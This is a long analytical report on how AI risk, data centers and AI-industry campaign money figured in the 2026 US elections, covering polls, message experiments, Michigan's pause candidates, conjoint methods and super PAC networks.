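Jain's poll, which The Argument magazine ran among 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, gives the clearest example of a serious worry that few voters treat as a top issue. 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, so only about 2% did both.

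Roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction named AI as a top issue (2 out of 27), compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else (4 out of 73). The numbers are rounded, and there may be no real difference. Expecting AI to kill everyone seems to hardly affect whether a voter treats it as a priority. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. Some respondents may also have called extinction "likely" without meaning it, or may believe it but see no candidate who could prevent it.

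Other questions produce much larger numbers, such as the 69% in Blue Rose's polling who expected AI to be mostly harmful if it became more intelligent than humans. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, dismisses this as a science-fiction hypothetical and prefers another result from the same slides, in which 44% were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% were pessimistic. The slides also include a question about AI's long-term impact on society, on which pessimists outnumbered optimists by 39% to 18%, so a campaign could cite them to describe the public as either evenly split or pessimistic.

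The phrase "loss of control" is ambiguous too. Mamo said voters "felt like the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". One commenter in a discussion of *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* on the website LessWrong argued that most people use the phrase to mean that companies, governments and employers control AI and they themselves don't. A safety campaigner who means that AI might escape *everyone's* control can easily mistake this for agreement.

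### What happens when campaigners raise these concerns

Polls like these measure what people already think. To learn whether a message has any effect, researchers have to show it to a randomly chosen part of a sample and compare that group with the rest. Most published tests of messages about AI use weaker methods.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Its lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk. The study used three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest, and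 those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method produces a ranking, so something always comes last, even if every message persuades people. The study had no control group that saw no message, and it did not measure votes. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could pull down the average, as a line about AI as a therapist did for mental health. A theme can also score well without leading to action. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

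Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor result for extinction partly to people's tendency to avoid thinking about death, though they acknowledge that they haven't tested this explanation for AI. Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest a simpler explanation, that people didn't find the danger believable. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which liberals and conservatives turned a dial to register their reactions as they listened. In July, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them.

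This is useful evidence, but the incident may not be the only cause, because Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script and didn't randomly assign people to versions. A finding that may matter more to campaigners is that participants already supported all six proposed policies in July, including federal testing and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. A campaign for such rules may not need to convince voters that AI could cause extinction, though the much stricter ban on superintelligence is harder to justify without that argument.

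*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) examines whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as campaigners sometimes fear. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, concern about current problems stayed high even after dramatic warnings, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative. The experiments measured concern, so they do not show whether the warnings change how people vote.

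Longer exposure may change views more than a short message does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk, debate and question session at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. However, the respondents had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. Few voters will attend an event this long before an election.

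Blue Rose came closest to measuring votes. It pooled experiments on more than 1,000 videos from January 2025 to March 2026 and estimated how much each one increased support for Democrats. Videos with "AI-specific populism" raised support more than videos on any other topic. The firm published a chart of the results but did not state the size of the effect.

The example it gives also does much more than warn about AI. The script claims that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises everyone a guaranteed job, an income protected up to $250,000, free health care and secure housing, all paid for by billionaires and corporations. Viewers may have responded to promises such as free health care rather than to the warning about AI. ITIF objects that the 75% figure has no credible basis. That is a good reason not to run the advertisement, but it doesn't affect whether the advertisement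 worked in the experiment. An opponent's rebuttal might change the advertisement's effect, but survey videos are usually shown without one.

Supporters of data centers also test messages. The Rainey Center read voters eight arguments and asked whether each made them more or less likely to support construction. Arguments about taxes and jobs did better than the one about competition with China. The claim that critics had spread lies and that new data centers bring their own power and recycle water did best, at a net 37 points. People are poor judges of what would change their minds, so the results mostly show which arguments they liked. Still, the results suggest that opponents of restriction would do better to talk about local benefits than about competition with China.

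### Which party voters trust on AI

Political scientists say that a party "owns" an issue when voters generally trust it to handle that issue better than its rival. Democrats have usually owned health care, for example, so they gain when a campaign turns to it. Neither party owned AI at the start of 2026. An NBC News poll in early March found that voters didn't trust either one to deal with it adequately, according to The Washington Times (2026). Climate Power's research in February found that 48% trusted congressional Democrats to protect communities from data centers, 43% trusted congressional Republicans, and 66% trusted their governor.

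A candidate of either party can appeal to such distrustful voters by promising restrictions, because neither party has a settled reputation on AI to overcome. But the candidate has to persuade voters from scratch, whereas a Republican who talks about border security benefits from decades of the party's work on the subject.

The parties are also divided internally. In Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, Abdul El-Sayed focused on the harms of data centers, while Haley Stevens criticized the industry less and promoted AI for small businesses. Mallory McMorrow, a state senator, proposed safety reviews and a tax on companies that use AI, but called a moratorium "wholly irresponsible and unsophisticated", according to Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?*. Sanders and his allies want such a moratorium. Construction unions and climate groups, both important to Democrats, can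 easily disagree about it.

Fortune (2025) reports that Trump's enthusiasm for building conflicts with the populism of other Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley, who has criticized the spread of data centers and rising electricity rates. Engagious found that conservative voters accepted specific safety rules more readily than "more regulation" because they distrust bureaucracy. Some of the men feared that China wouldn't restrain itself if the United States did, though most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

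Democrats and Republicans differ on data centers mainly in degree. In the August survey, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed local construction. Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* quotes Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin, as saying that data centers "don't have a partisan friend". The gap may be widening, though. Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports that hostility had grown faster among Democrats, and that in a July poll for Politico, 53% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters opposed a data center within three miles of home, compared with 33% of Trump's.

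The bigger change seems to be in which party voters favor on data centers. In the Hart Research poll, battleground voters favored Democrats on the issue by 21 points on Election Day, whereas neither party had led in August. Climate Power had an obvious stake in that finding. Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026) describes how the group advised Democrats in August to exploit the issue, and in November the group announced that they had succeeded. A shift toward Democrats is believable, since Trump kept praising data centers while Democrats paid for most of the advertising about them. But their lead on data centers may not extend to chatbots or superintelligence.

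### What candidates heard from voters

Candidates describe voters as much more preoccupied with AI than the polls suggest. A former congressman who ran for the House in southern Virginia in 2026 wrote in The New Republic that he had planned not to mention AI for the first few months, but voters asked him about it at every event in his first week. Parents wanted to protect their children from addiction and self-harm, and their own aging parents from scams. A 73-year-old watermelon grower thought "these rogue bots" might kill everyone. At one town hall, a third of the questions were about AI, and more than half were about AI or data centers.

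McMorrow told similar stories. At a brewery in a county that Trump won by more than 24 points, a Presbyterian minister told her that AI was "the greatest replacement". A construction worker welcomed the jobs that data centers would bring but wanted to know that what he built wouldn't spy on him or kill children abroad.

Children, jobs and distrust come up in both these accounts and the surveys. The construction worker's example shows that two of these concerns can lead one person toward opposite positions, which a yes-or-no question about data centers would hide. The Virginia candidate's stories about scams also point to a worry that many pollsters leave off their lists.

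But these encounters can't show how common a concern is. People who attend a town hall care more about politics than most, and those who ask a question care more about its subject. A small group with intense opinions could ask a third of the questions but make up only a few percent of voters. A Democrat's audience in a Trump county isn't typical of the county, either. Candidates also choose which encounters to retell. The Virginia candidate had worked on technology policy at Stanford and admits that he had spent years looking for excuses to talk about AI, and McMorrow met the minister the day after announcing her AI plan.

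Canvassing avoids some of these problems, because canvassers approach people who haven't come to hear a candidate. The LessWrong post about voters' openness is by a volunteer for Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. About 90% of the voters who stopped to talk had a full conversation about AI, which the volunteer had not seen with any other issue in about 160 hours of canvassing. However, only some passers-by stopped, and the voters lived in or around a highly educated part of Manhattan. *101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI* deliberately included poorer neighborhoods, but reports that the people interviewed there were still the wealthier residents.

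Bores's volunteer also reported four to eight "persuasive" conversations an hour. A conversation counted if the volunteer guessed that it had made the voter at least 15% more likely to support Bores and the voter took a leaflet or left a name and zip code. To check those guesses, the campaign would have had to canvass a random half of a group of voters and compare how the two halves voted.

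## Candidates who ran on restricting or pausing AI

At least two candidates in close races called for a pause on advanced AI in 2026, and both won. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed took the open Senate seat by about seven points, and William Lawrence beat a Republican congressman by about three in a district around Lansing. So a candidate can call for a pause and still win in a swing state, but it's much harder to say whether doing so gained either man any votes. Both were Democrats in a very good year for Democrats, their opponents also wanted some kind of restrictions on AI, and El-Sayed won by less than the Democrats who ran for statewide executive office in Michigan.

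Other winners had milder proposals. Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado had worked on state AI laws before they ran for Congress. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio campaigned against data centers.

### The two candidates who wanted a pause

That summer El-Sayed, an epidemiologist who used to run a county health department, proposed a federal agency to oversee AI development, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. On 9 September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic over fears that AI could end humanity, El-Sayed said his plan didn't go far enough and endorsed a pause, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026). In October he also called for a ban on "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models develop better versions of themselves, and said the pause should last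 until a new agency was in place to regulate the technology. He also wanted to halt data center development, Common Dreams reported.

He won his primary on 4 August, beating Representative Haley Stevens by only about one point. He endorsed the pause five weeks later, so the endorsement didn't affect the result.

AI wasn't one of the main subjects of the general election either. WKAR's *Abdul El-Sayed defeats Mike Rogers in Michigan Senate race, making history* lists the main subjects as the economy, health care, tariffs and the Trump administration's policies. NPR's *Democrat Abdul El-Sayed defeats Republican Mike Rogers in key Michigan Senate race* (2026) describes a campaign about public health insurance for everyone and corporate money in politics. El-Sayed called AI "the existential crisis of our time", but a voter could easily have supported him without knowing he held that view.

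His opponent, the former congressman Mike Rogers, backed a one-year moratorium on data centers in Michigan, so voters had no major-party candidate who opposed a temporary halt to construction. The candidates differed more on AI itself, since only El-Sayed wanted to halt its development. In October, Common Dreams cited a New York Times poll in which Michigan voters had more confidence in El-Sayed than in Rogers on AI, by 11 points. Other polls after the primary had shown a tight race, so AI was probably one of El-Sayed's stronger issues. But the poll didn't measure support for the pause separately, and some voters may have distrusted Rogers because he held at least $1.7 million in companies that stood to gain from AI and data centers.

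Lawrence, who co-founded the climate group Sunrise Movement, also won his primary before he called for a pause. Michigan Public's *William Lawrence wins Democratic primary for Michigan's 7th Congressional District* (2026) reports that he ran on regulating data centers and refusing corporate donations. Two candidates who were more moderate split the rest of the vote.

Lawrence announced his "Stop Tech Overreach Plan" some time after Trump's post of 14 September about guardrails. WKAR's *Lawrence calls for pause on advanced AI development, federal jobs program* reports that he wanted a moratorium on developing advanced models, outside safety reviews of all new models, liability for the harm they cause, a federal halt to data center construction, talks on an international treaty and a jobs program funded by a tax on AI profits. The plan would also reserve some decisions, such as criminal sentences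 and firings, for humans.

Lawrence argued for the pause on consumer protection grounds. An Anthropic researcher had put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Lawrence replied that even 1% would be too much, since the law doesn't tolerate even a 0.1% risk of a fatal accident from an ordinary product. This is a good way to explain the issue to people who know nothing about AI, because they don't have to believe the higher estimate, only that the risk isn't practically zero, which opponents of a pause often dispute.

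Representative Tom Barrett, the Republican incumbent, agreed with Lawrence on the need for an "aggressive policy", according to his spokesman. Barrett had introduced legislation to ban AI from offensive lethal weapons and from denying medical claims, and was also considering international treaties. He objected to a federal data center moratorium, arguing that land use is a local matter. According to WKAR's *Lawrence expresses confidence in closely watched Michigan congressional race* (2026), both candidates campaigned on regulating data centers and the development of advanced AI.

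Lawrence won by 51.0% to 47.7%, or 13,175 votes, according to the Michigan news service MIRS. Barrett had won the district by almost four points in 2024, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan primary results*, so the margin moved about seven points toward the Democrats. That was less than the shift of almost ten points across all of Michigan's House races. These results don't show whether Lawrence's position on AI helped or hurt him.

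The smaller gain has other plausible explanations. Barrett was now the incumbent, and he had broken with Trump over the war in Iran. Lawrence had to distance himself from old posts, including one calling for defunding the police and another telling an older Democratic senator to hurry up and die, according to CBS News' *Progressive William Lawrence beats GOP Rep. Tom Barrett in key Michigan district*.

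Barrett and Lawrence explained the result differently. In Michigan Public's *Barrett concedes to Lawrence as Democrats net another battleground victory* (2026), Barrett blamed "the worst year for Republicans in decades" and said he had come closer than candidates in any other competitive district in the country. But Bill Huizenga, another Michigan Republican, came closer, losing by 1.8 points. Lawrence saw an appetite for candidates who hold big technology companies accountable, but he also mentioned refusing corporate money, opposing war and lowering prices, so even by his account AI was only one of several reasons he won.

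### El-Sayed and the other Democrats on the ballot

One way to look past the national mood is to compare candidates of the same party who ran in the same state on the same day. Anger at Trump, the war in Iran and high turnout helped all of Michigan's statewide Democrats, so any gap between them must have come mostly from something else. MIRS gives these results:

| Office | Democrat | Democratic share | Republican share | Margin in points |
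|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | Jocelyn Benson | 54.6% | 43.7% | 10.9 |
| Secretary of state | Garlin Gilchrist | 53.8% | 43.5% | 10.3 |
| Attorney general | Eli Savit | 52.5% | 44.7% | 7.8 |
| U.S. senator | Abdul El-Sayed | 52.5% | 45.4% | 7.1 |

El-Sayed had the smallest margin of the four, 3.8 points below Benson's. This is evidence that calling for a pause did not give him a large advantage, although something else could have lost him even more votes.

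Some voters might well have opposed El-Sayed for reasons other than the pause. Trump repeatedly called El-Sayed, who is Muslim, a "jihadist". About half of the Michigan voters in the AP's survey considered his views too extreme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *El-Sayed says Michigan rejected ‘hateful, spiteful campaign’ after months of Republican attacks*. His positions on Israel alienated some Jewish voters, and Stevens endorsed Rogers in the last days of the campaign. Voters who found El-Sayed extreme could have been thinking of the pause, his health care plan or his religion.

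The comparison with Benson can't establish whether the pause helped or hurt El-Sayed. If the pause gained him two points and everything else cost him six, he would finish four points behind her. He would also finish four points behind if the pause cost him one point and everything else cost him three.

Benson isn't an ideal comparison either. Michigan Public's *Five things we learned from voter turnout in Michigan's 2026 election* (2026) reports that in three of the state's last five midterms, the winning candidate for governor did better than everyone else on the party's statewide ticket. Benson also disagreed with her opponent over data centers, so the subject was part of her race too. Savit, who was new to statewide office, may be a fairer comparison, and El-Sayed trailed him by only 0.7 points.

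The county results fit a national swing better than a vote about AI, because nearly every county in Michigan moved toward the Democrats from 2024. The AP reported that every county did. Michigan Public's preliminary data show one exception, rural Ogemaw County, which moved toward Rogers relative to the 2024 presidential race.

In Ogemaw, neighboring Oscoda and many other rural counties, El-Sayed and Benson also did worse than Democratic candidates for the same offices had done in earlier midterms. Rural voters were especially hostile to data centers in Heatmap's national polling, so that hostility should have helped El-Sayed in these counties if it helped him anywhere. Perhaps it didn't because Rogers had also promised a moratorium, or because rural voters had been leaving the Democrats for years over other issues.

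Another result from the same ballot shows how poorly a candidate's vote measures support for a policy. El-Sayed made corporate money in politics one of his main subjects, and Michigan's Proposal 2, a measure to limit political contributions, won 81.3%. The measure received 3.53 million votes and he received 2.52 million, so at least a million people who voted for it did not vote for him. Using his 52.5% to estimate support for limits on political money would have given a figure almost 29 points too low. Voters were not asked about a pause on AI, which could be much more or much less popular than he was.

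### Candidates who had worked on AI laws

Wiener and Rutinel had a longer record on AI than the pause candidates. As a state senator, Wiener wrote a strict safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 and a milder transparency bill that Newsom signed in 2025. Rutinel was a sponsor of Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) calls them the architects of two of the country's most sweeping state AI laws and reports that both won seats in the House.

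Both men had taken their positions long before the accidents of summer 2026, so they weren't reacting to that year's polls. That makes it somewhat less likely that they chose the issue because they expected it to help them win. But Wiener ran in San Francisco, where Democrats win even in bad years for the party, so his victory is weak evidence of what swing voters think.

Rutinel's race is more informative, because Colorado's 8th district is one of the most competitive in the country and he made his work on AI regulation central to his campaign (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). But Republicans had won the district by less than a point in 2024, so even a small part of the swing in Michigan would have let almost any Democrat win.

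Some other candidates who favored AI laws lost. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in June after the industry's supporters spent heavily against him. Public First, a political network that supports stricter regulation, backed 17 congressional candidates, ten of whom won. The national swing could not help those who lost in Democratic primaries, because their opponents were also Democrats.

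In principle, primaries test an issue better than general elections because voters can't decide by party label, and a candidate's position on AI may distinguish them from rivals with similar views on everything else. But turnout is low, and primary voters tend to be older and more partisan than other voters. They also often choose the candidate they think can win in November, as Michigan Public notes, so they may reject somebody whose AI policy they like.

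### Data centers and the Republicans who changed sides

Many more candidates campaigned against data centers than for a pause. In Texas, Hinojosa called for a moratorium on new data centers, an end to the industry's tax breaks and a requirement that developers pay their full electricity costs, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. She defeated Governor Greg Abbott, who had also announced a stop to new permits before the election. Brown campaigned against data centers in Ohio and won by about five points. The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026) reports that Democrats also won the governor's races in Ohio and Georgia after promising to restrict construction. Miller and colleagues describe similar successful campaigns by Rebecca Cooke in Wisconsin and several House candidates in Pennsylvania.

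The record is less impressive once Republicans are included. Abbott, Rogers and Barrett all supported some restriction on AI or data centers, and all three lost. If the position itself won elections, it should have helped them too. Voters may not have believed them, especially Abbott after he changed his position. But a simpler explanation is that party mattered far more than AI policy, and that in a bad year for Republicans, offering nearly the same AI policy as a Democrat wasn't enough to win.

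It is also hard to tell whether opposing data centers helped these Democrats, because very few similar Democrats praised data centers. The International Business Times reports that general-election advertising about data centers was almost entirely negative.

In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Senator Darline Graham in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Andrews wanted greater protections for children online and phone-free schools, while a super PAC linked to the AI industry supported Graham. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you". Bores went further, telling the same reporters that an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". Carson's claim is easier to defend, because Graham's defeat shows only that the industry's support wasn't enough for her to win, and she might have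 lost by just as much without it.

### Campaigns outside the United States

The Japanese party Team Mirai ("Team Future") wants the country to adopt AI faster. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and science-fiction writer, founded it in 2025 to modernize government with software and AI. The party won one seat in the upper house that July and 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house in February 2026.

Japan fills some of its seats by proportional representation, which gives parties seats according to their share of the vote. A voter who cares a lot about technology can therefore support a small party without wasting their vote, while an American with the same priorities usually has to choose between two large parties that disagree on many other issues. This makes Team Mirai's result better evidence of a constituency for AI than most American results. But the party also stood out in 2026 because it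 refused to promise a cut in the consumption tax when most of its rivals did, so some of its supporters probably wanted sound public finances and had no strong view on AI.

In South Korea, Lee Jae-myung promised about 100 trillion won of investment in AI and won the June 2025 presidential election with 49.4% of the vote. His main opponent, Kim Moon-soo, who also promised large investments in AI, received 41.2%. The election took place because the previous president, from Kim's party, had lost office for declaring martial law. AI could hardly have decided the race, but neither leading candidate saw an advantage in promising to slow it down. Parties that have made slowing AI their main promise are hard to find.

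### Why a win doesn't measure support for a position

Candidates consider their chances of winning when they choose their positions, which can make a position that loses votes look successful. Suppose that ten candidates endorse a pause in districts where they would otherwise get 54% of the vote, and that doing so lowers their share to 53%. Ten other candidates, who expect 49%, decide that endorsing a pause is too risky, and they lose. The pause candidates win all ten of their races and the others win none, even though endorsing a pause only reduced the vote. A bold position that gains votes can also look unsuccessful, if the candidates who adopt it are far behind and have little to lose.

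Candidates also run on several issues at once. El-Sayed and Lawrence endorsed each other before the primary, and Bernie Sanders supported both. One of Lawrence's volunteers told Michigan Public that he most valued the pair's support for Medicare for All and their stance on Palestine. His vote looks the same in the returns as that of a person who fears superintelligence.

The two Michigan victories shouldn't count as two independent tests of a pause, because the candidates had similar programs and shared a state, an election day and many of the same voters. A scandal or a late swing affecting one might well have affected the other.

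Some AI safety advocates are cautious about what the results show. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* says it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results. It adds that the newly elected officials who favor a pause tend to come from the progressive wing of the Democratic Party, and that it is uncertain whether stronger measures of this kind would have broader support. Greg Casar, who wrote the superintelligence ban with Sanders, made a much bolder claim, calling the election an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". He may be right, but the 2026 races are weak evidence for his prediction.

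### Experiments with hypothetical candidates

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by inventing the candidates. In a conjoint experiment, each respondent sees two short profiles and says which candidate they would vote for. The profiles list features such as party, occupation, health care policy and AI policy, which a computer fills in at random. A candidate who wants a pause is then no more likely than any other to be a Democrat, favor Medicare for All or face a weak opponent. Over thousands of profiles these differences average out, leaving the effect of supporting a pause on respondents' choices.

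Researchers usually summarize that effect with the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014). It is the average change in the probability that respondents choose a candidate when one feature changes from one value to another. The average runs over all respondents and over all the combinations of other features that both candidates might have. If the computer assigns every feature independently, the estimate is a simple subtraction:

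AMCE of a pause = share of candidates with the pause whom respondents choose − share of candidates without it whom they choose

For example, 2,000 people who each compare five pairs of candidates see 20,000 profiles in total. Suppose half of the profiles include a promise to pause AI. If respondents choose 5,300 of those 10,000 candidates and 4,700 of the other 10,000, the AMCE is 53% − 47%, or 6 percentage points.

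A policy's AMCE can be positive even if most people oppose it, or negative even if most people favor it, because the measure combines how many people like the policy with how much they care. Suppose 60% of respondents mildly favor a pause, and a candidate's promise of one makes them 5 points more likely to choose that candidate. The other 40% strongly oppose a pause, and the promise makes them 20 points less likely to do so. The AMCE is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20, or −5 points, even though a majority wants the pause.

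Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik criticized the common reading of the AMCE on these grounds in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (2022). Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto replied in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (2023) that the AMCE measures a position's average effect on vote share, which is what a candidate most wants to know. Both points seem right. In the example, a candidate should avoid the promise, but a journalist who reported that the public opposes a pause would be wrong. Researchers who want to know the majority's view should ask about the policy separately.

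Hypothetical choices in surveys can be close to real votes. *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments against Real-World Behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) tested this in Switzerland, where some towns once decided citizenship applications by secret ballot after voters received leaflets describing each applicant. The researchers gave survey respondents similar descriptions and compared their answers with the actual votes. In the best version of the survey, the estimated effects of applicants' characteristics differed from the real ones by about two percentage points on average.

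The survey method suits an American election less well than a Swiss citizenship vote, because it presents the AI policy to people who might never hear of it during a campaign. A respondent who reads six facts about a candidate, one of them about AI, will probably give the AI policy more weight than a voter who has seen months of advertising about prices. The invented opponent also doesn't reply that a pause would let China win. If the researchers leave out party labels, respondents have to rely on the other features, and the effect of the AI policy will probably look larger than it would in a real election.

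No conjoint experiment for the 2026 elections seems to have varied an American candidate's position on AI. Blue Rose's tests of campaign videos come closest, but they didn't isolate the effect of that position.

A useful experiment would resemble the Michigan race more closely. It could show every respondent a Democrat with El-Sayed's program, with the pause randomly included or omitted, and a Republican randomly assigned no AI policy, a data center moratorium like Rogers's, or a promise to build faster. If the pause gained votes against the Republican who promised to build faster but none against the one with the moratorium, Republicans could neutralize the issue by doing what Rogers did. If it gained votes against both, that would mean many voters care about AI development itself and not only about data centers. The experiment would need several thousand respondents in competitive states,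 because an effect of one or two points could decide a close race but would be too small to detect in a sample of a few hundred.

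## What campaign money did

Two networks of political committees tried to influence how the next Congress would regulate AI. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that would override state laws, while Public First wants stricter ones. People and companies in the AI industry provide most of the money for both, so the spending mainly reflects a disagreement within the industry. A network's budget shows how much a few donors care but doesn't measure how many voters agree with them. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, more than two-fifths of it in a single Manhattan district.

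### How the networks are built

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must name its donors in filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but those donors can be other committees or nonprofits.

Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future started in August 2025 with a promised $100 million. It copied the structure of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. A main committee collects the money and passes it to two affiliates. Think Big spends on Democratic candidates and American Mission spends on Republicans, so voters in a Democratic primary see the name of a committee that doesn't support Republicans. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of journalist Molly White's spending tracker, lists a fourth committee, Building the Future, which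 in mid-October 2026 began running ads for candidates who favor data centers.

Four people gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that White's tracker found in the filings. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. The network announced in April that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The difference is probably pledges, plus gifts to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

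Such a nonprofit can run ads that praise or criticize a candidate's record on AI. According to NOTUS, as long as it avoids phrases like "vote for" and "defeat", it only has to report its total fundraising to the tax authorities once a year.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. Like Leading the Future, it has a main committee, one committee for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy PAC), one for Republicans (Defending Our Values), and a nonprofit (Public First Action). The nonprofit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Citation Needed's *Networks* notes that some critics suspect Anthropic wants rules that would help its own business.

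Sledge reports that the nonprofit could not spend Anthropic's donations on elections, under a condition Anthropic set. The condition may matter less than it seems, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. According to the donor list in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), the nonprofit gave about three-quarters of the money Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised by the end of September.

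Two other groups had narrower roles. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, wants stronger AI regulation and campaigned against candidates the industry supported. Gold reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Meta set up the American Technology Excellence Project partly to counter state AI laws. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists that committee as dormant with $45 million but shows Meta spending on state races in Texas and Illinois through other committees, which fits the aim of countering state laws.

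Even the FEC filings don't always show who made an ad. The Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, complained in May that Think Big and American Mission had each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware corporations. Both registered on the same day and listed mail centers as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

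### The Bores primary

Alex Bores co-sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in the New York State Assembly. The law requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. In October 2025, Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring, according to WYSU (2026).

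Leading the Future made him its first target a month later. He wasn't close to leading a crowded field, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had boosted his campaign.

Think Big's first ad criticized Bores for wanting to regulate AI at the state level, Gold reports. The network's ad for Chris Gober, a Republican running in Texas, came out at the same time but called him a Trump conservative and didn't mention AI directly. Later ads attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that sells software to the immigration authorities. The Texas Tribune (2026) lists a Palantir co-founder, Joe Lonsdale, among Leading the Future's backers. An ad about Palantir could hurt Bores with Manhattan Democrats whatever they thought of AI laws, so even a large effect on the vote would be weak evidence about support for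 regulation.

Public First entered the race in February with $450,000 for Bores, after his opponents had spent $1.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By 9 June, two weeks before the vote, Think Big had spent $6.46 million against him and Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $3.90 million for him, according to each group's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026).

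Smaller super PACs roughly closed that gap. By early June, You Can Push Back, which the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds, had spent $1.9 million for Bores, and Dream NYC about $580,000, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Dream NYC's largest donor worked at Anthropic. Jobs and Democracy PAC then reported spending another $11.1 million in the final stretch, compared with $1.7 million from Think Big.

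In a June debate, Micah Lasher, a rival candidate and fellow member of the Assembly, suggested that Bores would be beholden to the technology companies backing him, Fortune (2026) reported. Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, about 5,000 votes behind, according to The Information.

Leading the Future spent more than $8 million, but the seat still went to a candidate who wanted much the same AI laws as Bores. Manhattan Democrats did not reject AI regulation by choosing Lasher, who had backed the AI law too and promised to pursue the same AI agenda in Congress (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). He was also the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him (Fortune, 2026).

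The network also lost donors over the race. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million, according to the Bloomberg article that NDTV Profit carried. In October the investor Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

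Both networks then mostly avoided contested general elections. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to such races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, largely in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. The main exception was South Carolina, where two of Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

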